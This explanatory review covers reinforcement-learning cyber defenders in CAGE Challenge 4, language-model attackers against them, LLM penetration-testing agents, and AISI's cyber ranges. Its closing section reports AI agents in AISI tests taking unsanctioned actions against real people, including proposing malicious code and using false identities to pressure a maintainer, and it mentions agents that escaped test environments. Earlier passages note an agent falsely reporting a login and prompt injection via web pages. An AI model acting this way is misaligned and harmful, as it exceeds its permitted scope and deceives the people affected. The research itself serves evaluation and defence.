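### Five defenders, each with part of the network

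CAGE Challenge 4 divides the defence among five defenders. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes a network made up of a headquarters, two deployed military networks and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts. The headquarters has three zones and each deployed network has two. Four defenders guard one deployed zone each, the fifth guards the headquarters, and the contractor's network has no defender.

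Every episode lasts 500 steps and uses a newly generated network. Each of the eight zones has 3 to 10 user hosts and 1 to 6 servers, for a total of 32 to 128 hosts. An episode has a planning phase and two missions, and during a mission some zones lose their connections to others. Each simulated user has a small chance of falling for a phishing message, which lets the attacker in. The defenders share one reward and lose points when users cannot work or reach a service and when the attacker uses Impact.

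The defenders' problem is

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_5}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{500} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t^i\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid o_t^i),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,c).$$

Defender $i$ chooses its action $a_t^i$ based on its own observation $o_t^i$, and $a_t$ is the set of all five actions. The attacker appears only as $c$, the code of its script, which is a fixed part of the environment. This is the one-sided model from the earliest work on the subject with the roles reversed, so that the attacker now follows the fixed rule.

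The script supplied with the challenge tracks its progress on each host. At every step it picks a host at random, with some preference for servers, and draws an action from a fixed table of probabilities. On a host where it has administrator access but has not yet looked for neighbours, it looks for them half the time and otherwise disrupts services, using either Impact or a milder action that degrades them.

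Actions also take time. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), Restore takes five steps, Remove takes three, and analysing a host or placing a decoy takes two. An attacker's exploit takes four. A defender that starts restoring the wrong host therefore can't do anything else in its zones for five steps.

The top four entries in this competition used hand-written rules. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the best trained entry, which came fifth and which researchers often call KEEP. It represents the network as a graph, and its actions apply to nodes and edges, so one policy can work on networks of different sizes. A later defender, H-MARL Expert, scored better than KEEP and is the strongest published defender, but it is still partly hand-written. It combines trained policies for investigating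 and recovering hosts with a fixed rule that switches from investigating to recovering when it finds malicious files.

Language models did badly in the same role. Shaikh and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams of language models averaged −2,547, compared with −493 for trained teams, and took about a hundred times as long to make each decision.

### Trident: training an attacker against a finished defender

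Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, reverse the usual arrangement by keeping the defenders' policies fixed and searching for the attacker's code $c$ that hurts them most. A language model writes the attacker's complete strategy before the episode begins, rather than choosing each action during it, and the strategy then runs for all 500 steps.

Three language models divide the work. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier attack, keeping successes such as a new foothold and sampling from the failures. A planner with 7 billion parameters uses the summary to write a strategy. A coder turns the strategy into a Python program and gets up to three attempts to repair errors. The program then runs against the defender in an isolated copy of the simulator, and the resulting log provides the reward for the planner, the only one of the three models that learns.

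An attack in CAGE 4 earns 0.3 each time the attacker gains administrator access, 0.2 for each Impact, and smaller amounts for ordinary access and scans. It loses points for failed exploits and invalid actions, and earns a bonus for achieving more per step. The planner writes eight strategies for each summary, and a training method called GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The planner receives a large penalty if its program tries to read information an attacker could not have, such as whether a host is a decoy.

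Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each defender. Four of these play CAGE 4. The fifth plays Cyberwheel, another simulator whose attacker actions come from ATT&CK. It can represent more than 100,000 hosts, but this test used 15, with a single defender that relies on decoys. The table gives the defenders' average scores, where lower is better for the attacker:

| Defender | Supplied script | Attacker trained with PPO | Untrained planner | Trained planner | Fall from script to trained planner |
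|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP (retrained) | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 | 541% |
| H-MARL, another version | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL (five separately trained defenders) | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 | 903% |
| Cyberwheel's defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 | 99% |

The average fall for the four CAGE 4 defenders is 628 per cent. A fall can exceed 100 per cent because the scores are negative. If $R_0$ is the score against the script and $R_1$ the score against the new attacker, the fall is

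$$\Delta=\frac{R_0-R_1}{|R_0|}\times 100\%.$$

KEEP lost 202 points against the script and 2,084 against the planner, an increase equal to 9.3 times the original loss. An average fall of 628 per cent therefore means defenders lost 7.3 times as much as before. In Cyberwheel the defender starts with a positive score, so a fall of 100 per cent takes it to zero and a larger fall makes it negative.

The average of 628 per cent gives most weight to the defenders that started with small losses. The combined losses of all four still rise severely, from 1,447 to 6,892 points, or by 376 per cent.

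The Cyberwheel result is harder to interpret. The defender earns points when the attacker wastes time on decoys, so a score near zero means that the decoys stopped working, but the score alone doesn't measure how many servers the attacker disrupted. The table also shows that the plain PPO attacker did slightly better than the trained planner, lowering the defender's score to −66. So in Cyberwheel, any attacker that trains against the defender seems to be enough, and the language model adds nothing.

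In CAGE 4, by contrast, the trained planner did far more damage than PPO, even though PPO trained on 3.3 times as many simulated steps. PPO did worse than the supplied script against the second H-MARL defender. The planner has an advantage because it changes only the script's action probabilities, its weights for choosing hosts, and its handling of new observations. The script still carries out the individual steps, so the planner never has to learn that an exploit comes before an escalation.

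### What the learned attacker exploited

The supplied script does not prioritise hosts by how far it has compromised them. In one strategy that Masukawa and colleagues present, the planner gives a weight of 10 to hosts it has only discovered or scanned, 20 to hosts where it has ordinary access and 30 to hosts where it has administrator access. It therefore chooses a fully controlled host three times as often as a newly discovered one. This matters because the attacker can disrupt services only on hosts it fully controls. The defenders had trained against an attacker that often moved on to other hosts after taking one, so they had seldom faced an attacker that kept returning to the same host.

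In Cyberwheel, the planner learned to abandon a host after three attempts that revealed no services, because such a host may be a decoy. Masukawa and colleagues say that it discovered this behaviour autonomously, but the researchers gave it a reason to avoid decoys by subtracting 0.5 from its reward for every contact with one. Without this penalty, the attacker earned points by attacking decoys repeatedly while the defender earned points for misleading it, so both rewards rose together.

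The CAGE 4 strategy has a similar history. The planner trained on logs from 12 hand-written attackers. One of them already gave fully controlled hosts ten times the normal weight, and another stopped trying to exploit a host after three failures. The planner probably combined and tuned such ideas, which is useful but less surprising than inventing them.

Rice and colleagues tested how much of the damage needs a language model. They set the same kind of probabilities and weights by hand, with no search, and called the resulting attacker Wrecker. It escalates more quickly after gaining access, almost always disrupts services on hosts it fully controls, and gives those hosts 64 per cent of the weight when choosing where to act. Against Wrecker, H-MARL Expert's score fell from −136 to −843, almost exactly the result Trident achieved. KEEP's fell from −187 to −1,116, about half the loss that Trident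 inflicted on the retrained version of KEEP.

They also changed the attacker one part at a time, which shows where KEEP's extra losses come from:

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Supplied script | −187 |
| Wrecker's faster progress on each host, random choice of host | −317 |
| The same, with 16% of the weight on fully controlled hosts | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
| 48% | −928 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1,116 |

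Faster progress accounts for only 129 of the 928 extra points lost, and the rest comes from the attacker returning to hosts it already controls. A good defender should be able to counter this, because an attacker that keeps disrupting the same host is not hard to find. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that sees the true state of the network and restores compromised hosts. The rule recovered 67 per cent of the loss that Wrecker added for KEEP and 59 per cent for H-MARL, which confirmed that much of the damage was avoidable. No real defender can see the true state of the network, so these figures show how much better a defence could be in principle.

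Wrecker was designed using Trident's format and with knowledge of its results, so a hand-made attacker may have been harder to find before Trident. Still, the comparison changes the meaning of the 628 per cent. The supplied script was so unfocused that a few sensible changes multiplied its effect, and the defenders' earlier scores were due in good part to that lack of focus.

Shaikh and colleagues also trained an attacker against H-MARL Expert. A fixed language model with 1.7 billion parameters sets a goal every 20 steps, and a small trained policy chooses each action. This attacker compromised at least one host beyond its starting point in all 200 test episodes. Of 14 language models acting alone, the best did so in 30 per cent of episodes, and eight never did. A policy trained without a language model also never succeeded, because it learned to keep looking for hosts, which earned a small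 reward each time. Shaikh and colleagues did not tune the rewards for this case, so the result is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning can do alone.

The measure is also lenient toward the attacker, because a defender that lost one host for a few steps and then restored it would still count as compromised. A variant of the attacker that reflects on each finished episode succeeded in 199 of 200 episodes with 541 attempts at exploits, escalations and Impacts, fewer than three per episode. The experiment therefore shows that H-MARL can't keep an attacker out, which the supplied script may well have shown already, but it gives little information about the damage.

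### Logs instead of flags, and actions that take time

Even with a better attacker, CAGE gives the defender tidier observations than a real network would. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) replaces the table of compromised hosts with log records. Every consequential action produces a record in the style of the Windows event log, such as a failed login or a new process. A program converts each record into a vector of 128 numbers, and each defender receives the average of the eight most recent vectors from its part of the network. Simulated ordinary users also produce records, so a defender that reacts to every burst of activity will isolate uncompromised machines.

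The network has 15 to 30 hosts in three zones, with one defender per zone. As in CAGE 4, actions take time, but here an action that finishes first can cancel another. For example, if the attacker starts a five-step exploit and two steps later the defender starts to isolate the target, which takes one step, the isolation finishes first and cancels the exploit. But the defender can't see the exploit while it is under way, because an action produces log records only when it finishes. The defender has to act on earlier evidence, such as a scan.

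In the ransomware scenario, the defender earns 5 for isolating a compromised host and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. If it believes with probability $p$ that a host is compromised, isolation has a positive expected reward when

$$5p-2(1-p)>0,$$

that is, when $p$ is above 2/7, or about 0.29. (This leaves out the small cost of the action and the value of stopping further spread.) The threshold resembles those in Hammar and Stadler's stopping games, but the defender now has to estimate $p$ from log text.

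Jankowski tested scripted attackers in NetForge RL, where an exploit fails unless the attacker has scanned the target. An attacker that launched exploits without scanning compromised no hosts over ten runs of 150 steps, and the defender kept 100 per cent of services available. A random attacker did no better. An attacker that scanned first compromised 2.3 hosts on average and reduced availability to 90.4 per cent. Testing against only the first two attackers would have given the defender a perfect result that had nothing to do with how well it defended.

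Nobody has trained a defender to a good standard on these logs. Jankowski's one training run, on a faster version of the simulator, replaces all the log text with a single alert number for each host. The simulated background activity comes from simple templates that a text-processing program can partly recognise by their vocabulary. Nobody has compared the simulated logs with those of a real network, so their realism is an assumption.

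### Working out what the attacker did

Defenders in CAGE 2 never observe the attacker's actions. Samaddar and colleagues try to infer them from the defender's observations before and after a step and its own action in between. If the bits describing a host change and the defender's action doesn't explain the change, the attacker probably caused it.

Their method first trains two neural networks together. One takes the first and second observations and the defender's action, and outputs a short list of numbers. The other predicts the second observation from the first observation, the defender's action and that list. The list is useful only if it captures what the attacker did. A third network then learns to reproduce these lists, and a fourth, trained on true labels from the simulator, translates them into named actions with a target host.

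| Attacker | Correct action and host | Correct action and subnet |
|---|---|---|
| B_line | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Meander | 77.7% | 97.5% |
| RedSwitch | 83.8% | 95.9% |

B_line's behaviour is the easiest to interpret because it is the most predictable. RedSwitch did not appear in training, but it combines two attackers that did, so it is only a mild test of an unfamiliar opponent. The method needs a separate model for each known attacker and true labels for its actions, and a real network would provide neither. If the system meets an attacker for which it has no model, it only records what happened for later study.

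The inferred action is the one the attacker has just taken, not its next one. Samaddar and colleagues plan to use the inference to improve the defence but have not yet done so. Its most obvious use would be to tell a defender which of several policies to follow. This would work like the selector from the early challenges and would depend on known attackers in the same way.

### Changing a defender's priorities after training

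A trained defender protects whatever its reward covers. Mujtaba and colleagues demonstrate this on an extended CAGE 2 network of 16 hosts with three additional servers (for logins, a database and a website) that the reward does not cover. A defender trained with PPO protected the operational server well but never acted to protect the other three.

Instead of training it again, they adjust its choices during the attack. Let $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ be the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{align}}$ a second policy that prefers actions protecting the chosen servers. The defender draws its action from the mixture

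$$\pi(a\mid o)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid o)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a\mid o),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and an operator can change it at any time. In the adaptive version, $\alpha$ is 0 until the defender notices that the attacker has hit one of the chosen servers, and then becomes 1 until the problem is over.

The next table shows results for a defender that must protect confidential data on two of the servers against an attacker that targets all three. The damage score is a weighted measure of harm to the three servers, and lower is better.

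| Defender | Original score | Damage to the three servers |
|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained with PPO | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixture, $\alpha=0.5$ | −991 | 0.29 |
| Mixture, $\alpha=1$ | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a bonus for protecting the servers | −723 | 0.27 |

On this network, retraining gives the best compromise, and the adaptive rule is hardly better than a fixed half-and-half mixture. Adjusting afterwards is faster than retraining and, on larger networks, more reliable. With 46 hosts and all three servers to protect, retraining mostly failed (damage 0.48), while the adaptive defender kept the damage to 0.08. But the adaptive defender's original score was −11,206, worse than the −8,343 of a defender that only monitors. An attacker driven off the three servers may turn to hosts that do count towards that score.

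The attacker again determines how much the change lowers the defender's score. Against an attacker that ignored the three servers, the adaptive defender for confidential data scored practically the same as the unadjusted one (−731 and −729). Mujtaba and colleagues also argue that retraining against one attacker can hurt a defender against others, citing a retrained defender that scored −955 against the attacker that ignored the servers, compared with −729 for the original. But the retrained defender also did worse against the attacker that targets the servers (−1,146 compared with −588), so its new priorities explain the drop to −955 at least as well as an unfamiliar attacker does.

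### What a high score shows

Let $V(\pi,c)$ be the average score of defenders $\pi$ against attacker $c$. Whatever the defenders are,

$$\min_{c}V(\pi,c)\;\le\;V(\pi,c_{\text{script}}).$$

The score against a script is therefore an upper limit on the score the defenders can guarantee against every attacker. For H-MARL Expert, that limit is −133. Trident's result lowers it to −850, and a better attacker could lower it further. A guarantee would require something like the equilibrium and exploitability calculations in Hammar and Stadler's smaller games. Nobody can yet do those calculations for a network of a hundred hosts.

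A high score against a scripted attacker shows that the defender has learned to find intrusions from partial observations, repair the right hosts and avoid excessive disruption, at least when the attacker behaves as expected. Doing nothing on Mujtaba and colleagues' network scores thousands of points below zero, so a score of a few hundred is a large improvement. In CAGE 4, a high score also shows that the defender can cope with new networks, since each episode generates one.

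Small differences between high scores mean much less. Rice and colleagues found that the challenge's evaluation program fixes the random numbers for the network but not for the defenders' own choices, so two runs of the same defender score differently. KEEP's average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and identical copies differed by up to 14.9. First and second place in the competition were 4.65 points apart. Scores differ far more between repeated training runs. Three runs of a repaired version of KEEP's training program ended with scores between −317 and −190, so a single published defender may be a lucky result of its method.

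The simulator also subtracts one point for every Restore, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables leave out. This penalty accounts for 41 per cent of KEEP's losses, or nearly 80 points per episode. H-MARL Expert beats KEEP by 51 points, and 40 of those come from ordering fewer Restores. A team that considered reinstalling a machine a minor inconvenience might therefore rank the two almost equal.

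If a defender chooses an action before its last one has finished, the simulator silently drops the new action, but still subtracts a point if it was a Restore. KEEP and H-MARL check whether the last action has finished, using information that the standard observation does not include. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in KEEP, its score fell by about 100 points. A new defender's poor score could therefore come from dropped actions rather than bad decisions about intruders.

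Defenders need better attackers in training as well as in testing. Masukawa and colleagues suggest that stronger attackers and defenders could train against each other in turn, but they tested only defenders that had stopped learning. Training both will probably be difficult, because in Hammar and Stadler's first experiment, an attacker and a defender learning on a four-node network sometimes kept adapting to each other in cycles.

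## Language-model attackers on real machines

In Trident, a language model wrote a strategy and a simulator carried it out. Since 2023, researchers have also let language models carry out attacks by writing commands for real machines and reading the output. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* dates the first paper on this to July 2023, when an agent could gain administrator access on a single vulnerable Linux machine. By December 2026, two models had taken over a hardened company network without human help.

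### Text in place of states and actions

A language-model attacker consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that runs the commands the model writes, returns their output and manages its memory. One step of an attack looks like this:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid g,m_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=U(m_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$$

Here $g$ is the goal, written in ordinary language, and $m_t$ is the text the model can read at step $t$. The model writes a command $a_t$, the machines return the output $o_{t+1}$, and the scaffold updates the text using a rule $U$. The simplest rule appends each command and output to a transcript. When the transcript outgrows the context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once, the scaffold has to drop or summarise some of it.

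| Part of the model | Attacker trained in a simulator | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | a fixed list, such as NASimJax's 640 | any command or program the model can write |
| Knowledge of the network | a belief or a table of notes | a transcript and written notes |
| Reward | a number after every action | none during the test |
| Next state | computed from the modeller's probabilities | whatever the machines do |

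A command of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in), each chosen from 100,000, can take $10^{100}$ forms. An agent that began with random actions would almost never find a useful one. A language model can find useful commands because its training on human writing has already made sensible ones likely. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* adds that company networks resemble one another. Over 90 per cent of the 1,000 largest companies manage their accounts with Active Directory, so knowledge of one network carries over to others.

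The missing reward also changes how an attack ends. The attacker in the 2012 POMDP stops when no remaining action is worth its cost. A language model has only a written goal, with no stated costs, and may stop by announcing that it has finished. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a test of several agents on a live university network. OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while human testers kept finding flaws throughout their ten allotted hours.

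In a POMDP, the belief sums up everything in the attacker's history that matters for its next choice. A complete transcript contains at least as much information, since anyone who knew the model's probabilities could compute the belief from it. But the language model doesn't do this computation, and its notes can be wrong. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that reported logging in with default passwords because the server had returned the code for a successful request. The server had only sent the agent back to the login page, which returns the same code. The agent treated the code as proof of a login, but the belief formula leaves the probability of a login unchanged if the code is equally likely whether or not the login worked.

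### A graph of facts outside the model

Early agents also lost track of what they had found. PentestGPT, released in 2023, was meant to prevent this with a task tree, a hierarchical to-do list that the model read and updated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Staying on the Attack Path* that such a list is still text in the context window and becomes too long in a large test. Their agent, Intentest, keeps its state in a database instead.

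The database holds a graph of facts and intents. A fact is something the agent has verified by running a command, and an intent is a line of attack it could try next. Arrows lead from facts to the intents they justify, and from a successful intent to the new facts it produced. On the three-host network, controlling the web server would justify an intent to scan the workstation. The scan would add the fact that the workstation runs system A, which would justify an intent to try the matching exploit. The software rejects any intent that does not start from a verified fact. If the verification is sound, the agent therefore cannot act on a login that it only assumes has worked.

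Wang, Zhang and colleagues model the test as a POMDP and present the graph as now holding the belief. Adding a fact corresponds to updating the belief, and the arrows limit the available actions. The correspondence is loose because the graph contains no probabilities, so it cannot record, for instance, that a failed exploit has made system A less likely. Facts are also immutable, so they go out of date if a defender patches the workstation, as the notes of StochNASim's agent do.

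The tests used web applications from hacking contests. Every agent in the table below used the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro and had at most 40 rounds per task. The percentages are out of 34 tasks, of which Intentest solved 30.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks | Rounds per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 100% | 91% | 75% | 88% | 7 |
| VulnBot | 73% | 36% | 25% | 44% | 23.6 |
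| Claude Code | 82% | 45% | 0% | 41% | 12 |
| Pentest-R1 | 73% | 27% | 8% | 35% | 20 |

Intentest's speed is more impressive than the last column suggests, because its average includes many hard tasks that the others failed.

The reason for the higher success rate is less certain. Intentest also has a recommender, which searches past attack reports for similar situations and suggests the next intent. Without it, Intentest solved the same tasks but needed 11 rounds on average instead of 7, and 18.3 instead of 9.4 on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that the graph determines which tasks the agent can solve and the recommender determines how quickly it solves them. But they did not test a version without the graph, and their evidence for the graph's importance is the comparison with VulnBot, which keeps its shared memory as plain text but differs from Intentest in many other ways.

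Keeping the attacker's state as text also gives the target a way to influence the attacker. In a POMDP, an observation can only change the attacker's belief, but a language model may follow instructions in a web page or log that it reads. Intentest's rule about verified facts is partly a defence against this, and the agent also runs its tools in isolated containers.

### Fewer, larger actions

Shrinking the list of actions again can also help the model. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, built MHBench, a set of ten emulated networks with 25 to 50 hosts each. Ordinary language-model agents could not carry out complete attacks on these networks, so Singer and colleagues put a layer called Incalmo between the model and the machines. The model selects a high-level task, such as scanning a subnet, taking over a host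 or copying out data, and Incalmo translates it into the necessary commands. Later researchers added defenders to MHBench.

With Incalmo, language models achieved at least part of the goal on nine of the ten networks, and even small models fully achieved it on five. A rough calculation shows why Incalmo helps. Suppose an attack needs ten tasks of five commands each, and the model gets each command right with probability 0.95. It gets all 50 right with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08. If the model only has to choose the ten tasks, with the same probability of getting each one right, and Incalmo handles the commands, the probability of success is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. Real agents can retry after an error, so the true gap is smaller.

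Incalmo's actions resemble those of NASim or the CAGE Challenges, except that they run on real virtual machines. They also share the main weakness of a fixed list, that the designer has to foresee what an attacker will need. On the university network, Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5, a far stronger model than the small ones that had succeeded on MHBench. Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid graph of tasks.

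### Ten testers and a university network

The university experiment covered about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, seven of them open to the internet. Most hosts ran Unix-like systems. Ten security professionals each received $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine with standard tools, and agreed to work for at least ten hours. Lin and colleagues' agent, ARTEMIS, used the same kind of machine. It has a supervisor that starts sub-agents and writes their instructions, and a separate module that checks whether each reported flaw is real. At the end of each session, it summarises its progress, clears the context window and resumes from the summary. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

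They scored the findings afterwards:

$$S=\sum_i (TC_i+W_i),\qquad TC_i=\begin{cases}DC_i+EC_i & \text{if the tester exploited the flaw}\\ DC_i-0.2\,EC_i & \text{if the tester only verified it}\end{cases}$$

$DC_i$ and $EC_i$ rate how hard flaw $i$ was to detect and to exploit. $W_i$ rates its severity, from 1 for a finding that is merely of interest to 8 for a critical flaw. A critical flaw with a detection rating of 4 and an exploitation rating of 5 earns 17 points if the tester exploits it and 11 otherwise.

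| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. But each agent ran only once, and Lin and colleagues say the samples are too small for statistical tests.

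GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, so the scaffold matters a lot on a network of this size. On Cybench, a collection of short single-host challenges, the two scaffolds did about equally well with GPT-5 (48.6 and 45.9 per cent). This fits the idea that memory and planning limit an agent mainly in long attacks. Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once, so it had apparently missed them more because it didn't know where to look than because it lacked the skill to attack.

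ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten human testers found a serious flaw behind a web-based remote console. ARTEMIS reported minor problems on the same machine but missed that flaw. But it broke into an old server that the human testers gave up on because their browsers refused to load the page. ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with several models, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The models date from 2025, so the scores understate what current agents can do.

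The university's staff knew about the test, and one of them watched the logs. They manually approved flagged actions that the defences would otherwise have blocked. A member of the research team also watched every agent and could stop it. In stochastic game terms, the defender saw the attacker and chose to let it through. The results are therefore an upper limit on what the same agents and people would have found against the university's normal defences.

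The comparison between them is fairer because the same rule applied to everyone, but the result could still change against a real defence. ARTEMIS attacked with up to eight sub-agents at once, and the experiment cannot show whether that would have set off more alarms than a careful human would.

### How the AI Security Institute builds its ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well new models can attack networks. It first adapted public hacking challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic and gave little information about defensive monitoring, so AISI began to build its own cyber ranges.

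Experts build each range as a chain of attack steps that starts when the attacker already has access to the network. AISI describes its best-known early range, The Last Ones, as a corporate network of about 20 hosts in four subnets, with a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The usual score is the average number of steps completed, plotted against the number of tokens used.

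Models make more progress when they have a larger token budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used produced about the same improvement in performance, with no sign of levelling off. A score therefore means little without the token budget, and a failure may only show that the budget was too small.

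In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with confidence.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI concluded Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI planned to build hardened and defended ranges.

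### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardened part of that plan, took five months to design, build and secure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate Active Directory systems for the company's offices, administrators and research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design.

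Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route to the target, so there is no list of steps to count and the main result is whether the model reaches the goal. The goal is to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research system's built-in administrator account. The model starts on a virtual machine with network access but no account on the company's systems, and receives only the objective.

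Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78 per cent, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in 20.

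According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A fixed list of actions could not represent it, because the models created some of the actions themselves.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. A model can reach OpenAI's internal Critical threshold by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

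### How the test conditions limit the result

Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each host, but it had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. The attacker could run experiments for hours, and failed ones only wasted time. Hoffmann's assumption that an attacker never loses a host therefore largely held, even though the machines were real.

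If a response team were present, the length of the attack would matter. Suppose the team had a 5 per cent chance each hour of noticing the intruder. An attack as long as the fastest run would go unnoticed with probability 0.76, one of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length with probability 0.45, and one of GPT-6 Astra's median length with probability 0.11. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and detection need not end an attack. A model that knew about the defenders might also work more quietly or more quickly. The perfect scores therefore do not estimate success against an active defence, and the result cannot show how far they would fall.

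AISI switched off the filters that normally block harmful requests, so the result measures what the models can do without them. This is the right test for judging the danger if someone gets around the filters or has approved access without them, but it would be misleading as a measure of the risk from the public version.

The setup error was a misconfigured router that let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first taking over the hosts that face the internet. In the three-host network, the equivalent would be an attacker reaching the database before entering the web server or the workstation. The result is therefore weak evidence about breaking in from outside, and much better evidence about what the models can do against hardened services once they can reach them. The error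 cannot fully explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range.

Independent evidence also suggests that the newer models are stronger. Irregular, a company that tests models against real systems, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Some smaller conditions made the network easier to attack. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on nested virtual machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network may also have been harder to attack because it had no real users and none of the neglected old systems that real networks accumulate, both of which often leave passwords exposed and connections forgotten. It was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. AISI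 adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

### When the environment is not closed

A simulator's transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ leads only to states the modeller has defined, so a NASim agent can do nothing worse than waste actions. An agent that writes its own commands can affect anything its machine can reach, so a cyber range contains it only if something blocks connections to outside systems.

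AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs.

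In the most serious case, an agent trying to solve the range proposed malicious code for a public open-source project, then created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed when its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

AISI stresses that this was not an escape, since the agents never tried to break out of the isolated machines and used a connection that AISI had left open. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed other cases in which agents did escape their test environments and hacked other systems. One known target is Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in exploiting it.

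AISI's explanation fits an attacker with a written goal and no reward. The agents were told to solve the range and had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. The model has no equivalent of a tester's signed scope statement unless someone writes the scope into the goal or enforces it on the network. Some prompts were also faulty and suggested that no solution existed within the intended scope. Faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents were acting as if the situation were fictional.

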